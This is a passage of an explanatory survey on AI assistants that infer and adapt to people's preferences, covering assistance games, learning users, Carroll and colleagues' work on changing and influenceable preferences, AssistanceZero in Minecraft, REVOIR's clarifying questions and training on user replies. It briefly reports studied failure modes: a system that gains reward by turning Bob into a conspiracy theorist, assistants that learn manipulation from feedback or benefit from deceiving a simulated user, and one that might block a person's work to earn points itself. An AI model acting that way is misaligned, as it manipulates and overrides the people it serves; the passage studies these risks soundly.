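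A different assistant would help the same person by sometimes using each format regardless of what she asks for, doing this less often over time, and otherwise following her most frequent request. Chan and colleagues prove that she and this assistant eventually use the best option almost all the time, as long as she most often suggests whatever has worked best so far. But the assistant can only teach her something by overriding her, which a deferential assistant couldn't do. An email assistant could get much of the benefit by offering a second draft with bullet points and letting her choose.

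Chan and colleagues trained assistants for simulated people who learn in different ways. Each simulation had four arms and 50 rounds, and each round paid 0 or 1. The table shows how much each assistant changed the total reward compared with no assistant.

| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant with the right model of her | Assistant that assumes she knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best arm so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
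| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| In proportion to each arm's chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| A noisy rule that psychologists use to model people | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, the assistant that ignored her learning left her worse off than having no assistant. An assistant with a wrong model of how she learns could also do harm, though usually less. The small loss with the right model in the last row comes from imperfect training, since that assistant could have avoided it by copying her suggestions.

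The person in the second row gained most from help. She switches arms after every failure, so she never settles on the best one and does badly alone. But the assistant can always tell from her next suggestion whether the last result was good, and can use this to work out which arm is best. With help, she fell only 3.5 short of the reward from always pulling the best arm, close to the 3.2 shortfall of the best learner without help. Likewise, a user who complains about every bad draft may be easier to help than one who weighs up all the drafts so far and comments rarely.

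Chan's later retrospective, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, considers the failure of the most-frequent-request rule the main result, but worries that the setting may be "so simplified as to be uninteresting". The original paper used no data from real people, and Chan thinks it left open how to build a model of human learning into a practical algorithm. Later work has extended the idea in simple settings. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) considers people who avoid risk, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) infers the reward of an artificial agent while it is still learning to plan its movements.

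### What a learner gives away

Watching a person who is still learning can also help an observer infer their preferences. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example in which an observer wants to know which fruit a person likes. The person has two buttons, one for an apple and one for a banana, but with probability ε the machine gives the other fruit.

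An observer can learn about an expert's taste from the button she presses because she knows how the buttons work. If ε is close to one half, the buttons make little difference, so the observer learns little from her choice. A learner who doesn't know how the buttons work presses one at random, sees which fruit she gets, and then presses the same button again if she likes the fruit or the other one if she doesn't. Her reaction depends on the fruit she got, so the observer learns just as much from it when the machine is unreliable.

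Suppose the fruit she likes is worth 1 and the other −1, she is noisily rational with β = 1, and the observer starts with even odds. After two presses, the observer's best guess is right this often:

| Chance of the wrong fruit | Watching an expert | Watching a learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 73% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 73% |

Giles and Chan found a similar pattern in a larger simulation, in which a demonstrator moved around a five-by-five grid with two rewards of unknown size. The learner's moves revealed more than the expert's when both chose noisily (β = 2), but less when both chose reliably (β = 10).

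It also depends on the observer knowing that it is watching a learner. There were 25 possible reward functions, so the true one started with a probability of 4%. After 181 demonstrations by a learner, an observer that assumed she was an expert had barely raised that probability. The early demonstrations misled it most. An observer with a roughly correct model of learning did much better, even when it had the details wrong. For one type of learner, it gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% under most of the settings it might have assumed.

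To infer a learner's preferences in this way, the observer has to see what happened after each choice. An email assistant that stores only the edits would lose that information. If a user tries bullet points, gets a confused reply from the client and goes back to paragraphs, the reply explains the change.

### Preferences that change on their own

A learner's behaviour changes while her underlying reward stays the same. If θ itself changes, exact updating can make an assistant slow to adapt. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds between "wants short emails" and "wants long emails", and each edit is four times as likely under the preference it supports as under the other. After ten edits in favour of short emails, the odds are about a million to one. If the person then moves to a job that calls for long emails, it takes ten edits in favour of long emails to return to even odds.

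The assistant can handle this by treating θ like the position of the robot in the corridor, which can change between observations. If it allows a 5% chance before each email that her taste has flipped, its belief in "short" never settles above about 98%, and two edits towards longer emails lower it to 43%. However, two careless edits can now mislead the assistant about someone whose taste hasn't changed. The designer also has to choose the 5% rate, and the right rate may differ between people and between preferences. The later section on remembered preferences covers how current models handle outdated ones.

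Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove guarantees that need no such rate. Their game repeats for T rounds, and its hidden state is the person's preference θ, which only she sees and which can change every round. In each round, both players receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

They compare the result with the best fixed pair of policies. One policy maps each θ to an action by the person, and the other maps each of her actions to a response. Together they work like a convention, such as "if I want a short email, I write 'brief', and you write one paragraph". Her preferences can change every day under an unchanging convention. The α-assistance regret is

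α × (total reward of the best fixed pair in hindsight) − (total reward they actually earned)

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning algorithms for both players, with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors and terms for the number of available actions, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. In the long run, the pair earns on average at least 63% of what the best convention would have earned.

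If the user and the assistant share a codebook before they start, the rate improves from T^(3/4) to √T, the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The codebook translates sequences of the user's actions into policies for the assistant, so she can announce a new convention instead of waiting for the assistant to discover it. Over 10,000 rounds, the two rates average 0.1 and 0.01 per round, ignoring other factors.

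The 63% comes from a limit on computation. Suppose the person has two signals and the assistant has several templates, each suiting some of her possible tastes. The best convention assigns the signals to the two templates that together suit the most tastes. With many signals and templates, this is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than 63% of the best coverage is NP-hard. An efficient learner with a better factor could also beat 63% on maximum coverage, so none exists unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists expect. This limit applies to the hardest games, and a pair may do much better in an easy one.

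In the proof, the person's algorithm plans for both players and rarely changes the plan, while the assistant's algorithm learns by trial and error which response to each of her actions yields the most reward. A designer could implement the assistant's algorithm, which is standard online learning, but no user will run an optimisation algorithm over all her past preferences, as the proof requires of the person.

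The guarantee also relies on the assistant seeing the reward in every round, which it never does in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' original game. An email assistant would need an honest score for every email, and a thumbs up is only a rough substitute.

The other major assumption is that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. The person's taste may change every day, but not because of anything the assistant did. In an appendix, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give an example without this assumption, in which an opponent chooses each new taste after studying the history of the game. There are three tastes and two signals, and the pair earns 1 whenever the assistant correctly guesses the current taste.

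In hindsight, a fixed convention could have ignored the rarest taste and got the other two right every time, earning at least 2/3 per round on average. But each signal can make the assistant guess only one taste more than half the time. With two signals, there is always a taste that it guesses correctly at most half the time, and the opponent picks that one. The pair therefore earns at most 1/2 per round on average, so its regret is at least T/6, however large T is. With more signals, but still fewer than there are tastes, the guaranteed gap per round rises towards 1/2.

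This result rules out a guarantee that covers every way preferences might respond to an assistant, but it doesn't show that learning fails for real users. The proof requires an opponent who is trying to defeat the pair and a person who has fewer signals than tastes, whereas a real user faces no such opponent and can type a whole sentence. The question remains open for milder kinds of influence and for long interactions under one lasting preference, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list as future work.

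Assistance regret would also be a poor measure of an assistant that influences the user's preferences, because it takes the actual sequence of preferences as given. An assistant could have very low regret if it persuaded the user to adopt preferences that are easy to satisfy.

### Which version of the person should count

Suppose Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask whether the assistant should serve Alice's earlier or later preferences. The question gets harder if the assistant helped change her mind, for instance by soothing her worries about her health because that made her more satisfied.

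In their model, θ can change from step to step, depending on the assistant's actions. θ stands for the person's whole state of mind, including beliefs and moods, as far as it affects how she judges what the assistant does. Each θ can be used to evaluate every step, including steps taken while she was in a different state of mind. Christiano and Taylor's answer to Armstrong, that an assistant can't influence a θ fixed in advance, doesn't apply here because θ isn't fixed.

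In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts in his natural state. Over ten steps, the two simplest policies receive these totals, depending on whose judgement counts:

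| Who judges | Always do nothing | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each step accepts one loss of 100 and then gains 100 at every later step. Judging only by his satisfaction at the end is worse, because his original objection doesn't count at all.

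Carroll and colleagues tell another story with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired. Once she has energy, she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would side with the later Diana, though others would call the nudging paternalistic. It may seem obvious that the first Bob should decide in his case, but anyone who sides with both him and the later Diana can't be following a rule based only on the numbers.

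Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | It ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person she would have become without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on that path |
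| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with her preferences kept on their natural path | It often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | It limits the system and still allows some influence |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | Somebody has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | It often permits only inaction |

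ParetoUD, one of the paper's own proposals, allows only policies that every possible version of the person likes at least as much as having no help, and picks the best of these. It does nothing for either Bob or Diana, which is correct for Bob but leaves Diana on the couch.

The initial-reward objective most resembles an assistant that learns a person's tastes in the first month and then keeps to them. It can lock in old preferences, but it can also push someone away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. To satisfy his initial preference, the system urges him to become a poet and keeps him at it while he is miserable. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not be enough, because once a system has changed someone, that person will endorse the change.

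Standard RLHF is closest to the final-reward objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. The section on deployed assistants covers manipulation that models learn from user feedback.

Limiting how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably help either. The system gains from influencing Bob only when it plans at least three steps ahead, so a short horizon protects him. But a short horizon encourages clickbait. A sensational headline gets a click today and makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

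A designer could try to adapt CIRL to changing preferences by treating the person's state of mind as part of the state of the world, with one fixed reward function that covers every state of mind. Carroll and colleagues argue that this either amounts to real-time reward, with the results above, or leaves open which state of mind should be used to evaluate each step. They also prove that once the designer has chosen an objective, the problem reduces to an ordinary one with a fixed reward. The mathematics of fixed rewards therefore still applies when preferences change, but the designer must first answer the question about Alice.

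These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows every θ and how each action changes it. To learn this in practice, they suggest pooling data from many people who pass through similar states of mind. One person's history wouldn't be enough, because it contains only the changes she actually went through. An assistant that has drafted her emails for a year can't observe how her taste would have developed without it, and two of the eight objectives depend on that. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no theory of how to do it.

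In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat the development of preferences as the thing to control. They want designers to ask how a system changes what people want over time, and to keep those changes coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. On this account, Alice's first request expresses a goal and her second a want, and an assistant could record both instead of letting the newer one overwrite the older. The layers don't determine which request it should follow today, because she may have given in to temptation or decided that the diet wasn't worth it.

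Kanwal and Tran also cite decades of research in which the way people are asked affects what they prefer. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Choosing can also change preferences, mostly when they were weak or uncertain. In CIRL, asking the user about email length reveals θ but doesn't change it. If she had never thought about length, though, her answer may be the start of the preference, and every short email that follows reinforces it.

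## Experiments with assistants that infer a person's goal

Researchers can avoid unknown or changing preferences by giving a person a fixed goal and testing whether an assistant can infer it from what she does. These experiments began with robots and small grid games and now include language models.

### Pushing a robot arm

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, studied a robot arm that carries a cup to a table. If the arm holds the cup too high, a person can push it down. Under impedance control, the most common way for robots to respond to a push, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when she lets go, so she has to keep pushing. The robot in this study instead treats the push as evidence about θ, the weights on features such as the cup's height and angle.

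Planning with a full belief over θ would take too long while someone is pushing, so the robot keeps only its single best estimate. It responds to a push in four steps:

1. It starts from the path that is best under its current weights.
2. It bends that path in the direction of the push, which gives a guess at the path she wants.
3. It adds up each feature along both paths and adjusts the weights: new θ = old θ + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path).
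4. It plans a new path with the new weights and carries on.

The constant α sets the size of the adjustment. If the corrected path runs closer to the table, the weight on closeness goes up, and the robot keeps the cup low for the rest of the movement. The rule approximates Bayesian updating under the assumption that the person is noisily rational and also wants to push as little as possible. Because the robot plans as though it will know θ at the next step, it never acts just to find out what the person wants.

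Ten people from Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, tried this robot and one with impedance control. The three tasks were to get the arm to keep a cup upright, carry it lower, and keep it away from a laptop. Participants did each task twice with each robot. The researchers chose the goals and showed participants the desired path beforehand. With the learning robot, people pushed less hard in total and for less time, and the arm's path was closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for all three measures). On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other robot. They didn't find the learning robot any more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

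Bajcsy and colleagues showed that a correction can improve the rest of a 15-second movement, but they did not settle when the robot should apply what it has learned to a new task. They also gave the robot the relevant features in advance, and only one feature needed correcting in each task.

### Unintended corrections

With more features, a push can change one the person didn't mean to change. Suppose she pushes the cup towards the table and accidentally tilts it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the push changes closeness by 0.3 and tilt by 0.1. The rule above adjusts both weights, so the robot learns that she likes the cup tilted. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared this rule with one that adjusts only the weight of the feature that changed most, here closeness.

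The two rules worked equally well for a simulated person who corrected the robot perfectly. A simulated person who tended to pull the cup towards herself by accident had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps when it adjusted every weight, and 3.56 when it adjusted one weight at a time.

The results with 12 real people were mixed. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, the robot that adjusted one weight at a time ended up with more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, that robot was better at leaving the angle alone but worse at learning the right height. In both tasks it made fewer adjustments in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned, though they knew which rule it was using. They didn't push significantly less or for a significantly shorter time.

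An email assistant faces the same choice. A user who deletes two paragraphs to shorten an email may also remove its only friendly sentence. If the assistant adjusts every weight, it will make her next email colder as well as shorter. If it adjusts only the weight for the feature that changed most, it will miss cases where she meant to change both length and tone.

Later work relaxed other simplifications. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, used a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an estimate and its uncertainty, so that the robot could take that uncertainty into account. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes a way to interpret connected corrections together. This would help when a person deletes a paragraph and then adds a sentence summarising it, since neither edit makes sense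 alone.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) considers corrections unrelated to any feature in the robot's model. Suppose the model includes only height and tilt, and the person pushes the cup sideways to keep it away from her laptop. Tracking uncertainty doesn't help, because the robot only compares its hypotheses with one another and doesn't check whether any of them is right. Bobu and colleagues' robot checks whether the push would be a good way to achieve any goal it can represent, and learns less from the push if it wouldn't. In a study with people, this reduced unintended learning. It is a more gradual remedy for missing features than the test by Milli and colleagues, after which the assistant either keeps obeying or acts on its own estimate.

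### Building houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* describes an assistant for a much larger game, in which it helps a person build a house in the block-building video game Minecraft. The house has to fit in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant doesn't. The blueprint is θ, so there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or breaks a block, and lose one for every mistake.

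The assistant can give some help while knowing little about the blueprint. For example, it can dig out a foundation once the person has outlined it. Placing a particular block requires more confidence. If the assistant thinks the block is right with probability p, placing it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so it should place the block only if p is above one half, ignoring anything it might learn from the person's reaction.

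The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. PPO could easily build a house when it knew the blueprint. As an assistant that didn't know it, it learned to do almost nothing. The researchers suggest several reasons:

- The reward includes points from the person's actions, which the assistant can influence only indirectly.
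- Even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point.
- Episodes last up to 1,500 steps, so it is hard to tell which action led to which reward.

Early in training, the clearest pattern in this noise is that placing and breaking blocks usually loses points. An assistant trained with PPO therefore stops doing both before it has learned to predict what the person is building.

Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, with extra encouragement to place correct ones, helped slightly. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant would have a reason to stop the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

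### Separating prediction from action

AssistanceZero learns to predict the house separately from learning what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess and Go by simulating possible continuations of a game. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules and the winning condition. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or what will earn points, so it has to predict both. Its neural network has four outputs:

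- how promising each of its own actions is
- how much reward to expect from the current position onwards
- the probability of each kind of block at each position in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next

To choose an action, the assistant runs many short simulations. In each one, it picks a promising action, samples the person's action from its predictions, and scores both using its current probabilities for the blueprint. When a simulation reaches a new position, the assistant estimates the remaining reward and updates its assessment of the actions that led there. It then favours the action it tried most often in the simulations. During training, the network learns to imitate the results of this search. It also learns to predict the blueprint and the person's actions by comparing its predictions with the real ones.

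The table shows results for 1,000 games on houses that the assistants hadn't seen in training. The person was a simulation trained to imitate human players.

| Assistant | Person's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant | Share of the house completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – | 71% |
| PPO | 203 | 0% | 72% |
| PPO with the best adjustments | 191 | 7% | 74% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% | 80% |

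The person did about a fifth less work with AssistanceZero, and the pair completed more of the house. After training, the assistant did just as well without the search, using only the network's first output, so the search is useful mainly for training the network.

The network's weights don't change while it plays with a person. It keeps what it learns about her house in short-term memory for that episode, and this memory works like the belief in CIRL. When the researchers removed it, the assistant stopped being useful. During training, the network's predictions also drifted towards the houses it had trained on most recently, a problem similar to catastrophic forgetting, so the researchers added a penalty for departing from earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the share of the house built by the assistant fell from about 25% to 18%, although the margins of error were wide.

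### Modelling the builder

An assistant trained with a simulated person may fail with a real one, so the researchers compared eight ways of simulating a person. They recorded five people building houses over 18 episodes. In half of the episodes the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player acted as the assistant.

Two of the simulations learned to build by maximising reward, and one of these approximated the noisily rational model. They predicted people's actions badly and built far too fast, completing about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. Three others imitated the recordings. They predicted individual actions well, but small errors accumulated, and the best of the three completed only 71% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for people. The last three used piKL, which starts from an imitation of the person and uses search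 to favour actions that earn reward. They predicted actions almost as well as pure imitation did and built at about the same speed as people.

Assistants trained with the piKL simulations did best when paired with the other simulated people, and those trained with the reward maximisers did worst. This is evidence against relying on the noisily rational model when the possible goals are as complex as a house. A few hours of recordings were enough to do much better, but they came from people working from a known blueprint. An assistant learning a user's taste in emails could record her edits, but it would have no equivalent description of her goal to pair with them.

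With the best piKL simulation, AssistanceZero reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179 and built 26% of the house. The researchers compared it with two assistants trained using common methods for training language models. One learned to predict a builder's next action, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. The other was the same model, trained further to imitate the experienced human assistant. Neither saved the person more than about five actions. The second had only recordings of the human assistant to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise in as many simulated games as it needed. The researchers didn't compare it with full RLHF because they saw no good way to judge single moves, such as a step to the left.

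### One broken block

Sixteen people then tested the assistants. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human assistant. The researchers didn't tell them which assistant was which. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). They rated the assistants' helpfulness on a five-point scale, and the average ratings were 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant, 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the human expert.

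Several participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height from that single correction and broke the others.

This is the scope problem from the email example, and the assistant solved it with its prior. It had trained on many houses, in which the top of a wall is usually level, so evidence against one block was also evidence against its neighbours. If those houses had usually had battlements, the assistant should have inferred something different from the same correction. An email assistant would need similar experience of how people's preferences fit together, for example whether someone who shortens one email to a colleague usually wants short emails to all colleagues. The person in the Minecraft study could also see a wrong inference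 at once and replace the block, whereas an email user may not notice for weeks that the assistant has been shortening the wrong emails.

*AssistanceZero* also proposes a way to train language models with assistance games. The person's and the assistant's messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play a person with that task, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions when the description contains more than the person says at first. It would also gain less from deceiving the simulated person, because the judge knows the real task. For programming, θ could be a set of tests, some hidden from the person, so that the assistant gains by fixing bugs the person hasn't noticed.

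Tests work well for programming, but to score a draft email, the judge would need a sufficiently detailed description of the person's taste. Any preferences the description left out would not affect training. The results with simulated builders also suggest that the outcome would depend heavily on how closely the simulated person resembled real users.

### When a question is worth asking

A language-model assistant can apply the same framework without further training. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, present REVOIR, a method that decides whether to answer an ambiguous request or ask about it first. It compares two quantities:

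value of asking = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question − cost of the answer

value of acting = expected reward now + expected value of acting again after a correction − expected cost of the correction

REVOIR asks the person only if the value of asking is larger than the value of acting. The costs represent her time and effort, and she can set them. If she can't correct the assistant, the value of acting is only the immediate expected reward.

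Suppose a person asks for a reply to a client, and the assistant doesn't know whether she wants a short or a detailed one. The right kind is worth 1 to her and the wrong kind 0. Asking and answering a question costs her 0.1 in total, and correcting a wrong draft costs 0.15. With these invented numbers, the options are worth:

| How sure the assistant is of its best guess | Ask first | Act, if she can't correct it | Act, if she corrects every wrong draft |
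|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

When the assistant is 60% confident in its guess, it should ask her before sending the reply on its own, because she can't correct an email that has gone out. If she will see a draft first, it should write one without asking. Correcting a draft takes her more effort than answering a question, but she has to do it only 40% of the time.

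Many other methods choose questions by information gain, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. This can favour useless questions, such as asking Alice what colour she would paint her house when she wants a pie. Such a question has zero value of information, so it isn't worth asking if doing so takes any time or effort.

The calculation requires probabilities for what the person might want, but a language model can't list every possible intention. For ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR therefore has the model propose five interpretations of the request and score how well each fits the conversation, then converts the scores into probabilities. The model then drafts five possible questions, predicts how a person with each intention would answer them, and estimates how good its reply would be after each answer. REVOIR considers only one question ahead, so it can undervalue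 a question whose answer is useful only when combined with the answer to another question.

### Results with simulated users

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. One language model played a user who had a particular meaning in mind, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. They mainly compared REVOIR with ReAct, a common method in which the model reasons in words and decides for itself when to ask questions. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model they tested. "Interruptions" counts both questions and corrections.

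| Method | Interruptions, no corrections allowed | Score | Interruptions, corrections allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| ReAct, choosing from 20 attempts | 5.6 | 0.56 | 7.2 | 0.55 |
| Information gain, best setting | 5.3 | 0.54 | 6.9 | 0.58 |
| REVOIR, highest question cost | 1.9 | 0.54 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR, best setting | 5.6 | 0.55 | 3.6 | 0.57 |

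With this model, REVOIR's scores are close to those of the other interactive methods, and a model that already knew the answer and only had to phrase it scored just 0.62. REVOIR's advantage is that it interrupts the user less. It was also the only method that interrupted less when the user could correct it.

With Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR also gave more accurate answers than ReAct. GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct rarely asked questions when set to reason for longer. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to decide whether to ask. The models tested were all small or fairly old, so the strongest current ones may behave differently.

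When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned for longer and answered directly, it scored higher than any of the methods that asked the user questions. It did so by listing the actors from four versions of the film, and the scoring didn't penalise long answers. Listing the possibilities can work well for a factual question, but not for a task like sending an email, where the assistant has to choose one version.

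In the second test, which was closer to personal assistance, the assistant had to prepare meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied about 50% of the preferences, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions. When the researchers also gave it the preferences of other simulated users as examples, it satisfied 56% for new users. A model trained specifically for this task reached 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. As with the walls in Minecraft, examples of how other users' preferences fit together made it easier to infer those of a new user.

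### The imagined user and the real one

REVOIR's estimate of a question's value depends on its internal model of how the user will answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deliberately made this model different from the simulated user in the test. The two had different instructions and ran on different language models, and only the simulated user was given the true intention.

Another experiment used a simulated user who gave unhelpful replies, such as "Just go with your best guess", 20% of the time. REVOIR did not account for such replies, but when it couldn't be corrected, it still gave the most accurate answers with both Llama models. Its accuracy held up even when most replies were unhelpful, while ReAct's fell.

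To check the simulated user, the researchers had people read some of the conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. These people agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. In most disagreements, they accepted an answer that the simulated user had rejected. A real user might therefore correct the assistant less often than REVOIR's tests assume. No one has yet tested REVOIR with real users, who might also answer a different question from the one it asked or become annoyed by repeated questions.

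The cost of a question differs between people too. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to adapt to it. The model receives two numbers, α for the cost of a question and β for the cost of a word, and learns to maximise

accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer

If a question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, the model should ask it only when α, the penalty for asking, is below 10. When β, the penalty for words, is low, the model can instead answer several interpretations at once. The researchers trained it on conversations with a simulated user, and it also adapted to penalties it hadn't seen in training. Models that only received the penalties in their instructions mostly failed to adjust to them. Berant and colleagues suggest that an assistant could infer α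 and β from a user's feedback, but leave this to future work. Someone who works with an assistant for months would give it plenty of evidence by answering some questions and ignoring others.

### Questions about lasting preferences

In all these experiments, the goal lasts for only one task, whether that is an arm movement, a house, an answer or a meal. The researchers can also define success exactly, for example as a block in the right place. A user's taste in emails lasts much longer, and she may not be able to describe it well enough for anyone to score a draft by it.

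A question is more valuable when the goal it asks about lasts longer. In the email example, an assistant that is 95% sure the person wants short replies shouldn't ask before sending one, because the penalty for asking is 0.1 and the answer improves that reply by only 0.05 on average. If the same preference applies to the next 20 replies, asking once improves them by 1 in total. An assistant that considers only the current task, as REVOIR does, would therefore ask too few questions about lasting preferences.

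That calculation assumes the assistant would otherwise never find out that it was wrong. If the person would correct the first bad draft, the assistant would learn the same thing from the correction. The chance that she would have to make one is 5%, and the expected loss is less than 0.01, so asking would again waste her time. The questions most worth asking are about lasting preferences where she is unlikely to correct the assistant's mistakes, such as the tone of emails it sends without showing her.

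## Experiments that train language models on users' replies

Most language-model assistants have no explicit belief to update, so several research groups have tried training the model itself on what people write back.

A free-form reply is hard to use directly as training data. If a person reads a draft and writes "too long, and drop the greeting", she has given neither a score nor the draft she wanted. The model can usually write a better second draft from her reply, but to make the improvement last, a developer has to turn the reply into something training can use, such as a score, a better answer or a change in the probability of particular words.

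### Early methods

In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao and colleagues (2024) stored what their assistant learned as text. They assumed that a hidden preference explains a user's edits. The assistant infers a written description of that preference and follows it in later drafts. It did better than the alternatives on two tasks in which GPT-4 played the user. They left both testing with people and training on edits to future work.

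In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on real people's reactions. After an interaction, the model uses what the person said next to judge whether each of its own turns was good, then converts that judgement into a numerical reward. This worked over a long series of deployments without annotators. However, the model learned only the study's one task and probably lost some of its other abilities. A single number also discards most of what a person said, since "too long" and "wrong client" both become a low score.

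### Rewrites and written profiles

Jin and colleagues keep more of the content. Their method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), has two versions. One uses follow-up messages that contain feedback. The model rewrites its original answer in light of the follow-up, which gives a pair of answers, the rewrite y⁺ and the original y⁻. Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the weights to increase

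log [π(y⁺ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁺ | x, p)] − log [π(y⁻ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁻ | x, p)]

Here π is the model's probability of giving an answer, π_ref is the same probability before training, and x is the conversation so far. A language model writes the profile p, a short description of the user's preferences, from that user's past conversations. Because both probabilities depend on p, the model can learn to answer differently for users with different profiles.

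The other version covers requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 answers to each request, a reward model scores them given p, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become the pair.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on ChatGPT conversations from the public WildChat collection. For 100 users, a judge model read each user's past conversations and compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

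| Training | Fit to the user | Fit, with profile | Overall | Overall, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 39.8 | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| Rewrites that ignore the feedback | 52.5 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 47.3 |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 54.6 | 62.5 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Rewards that ignore the profile | 52.7 | 54.2 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Rewards based on the profile | 61.0 | 62.3 | 51.3 | 52.5 |

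Much of the improvement didn't depend on the feedback. Training on rewrites that ignored it raised the overall score from 32.5 to 46.3, and using the feedback to guide the rewrites added another 5.7 points. The profile helped the untrained model little, but it improved the fit by 7.9 points after training on guided rewrites, so the model seems to have learned to use a profile. Ten people who compared answers preferred the two trained models to the untrained one 72.6% and 74.0% of the time.

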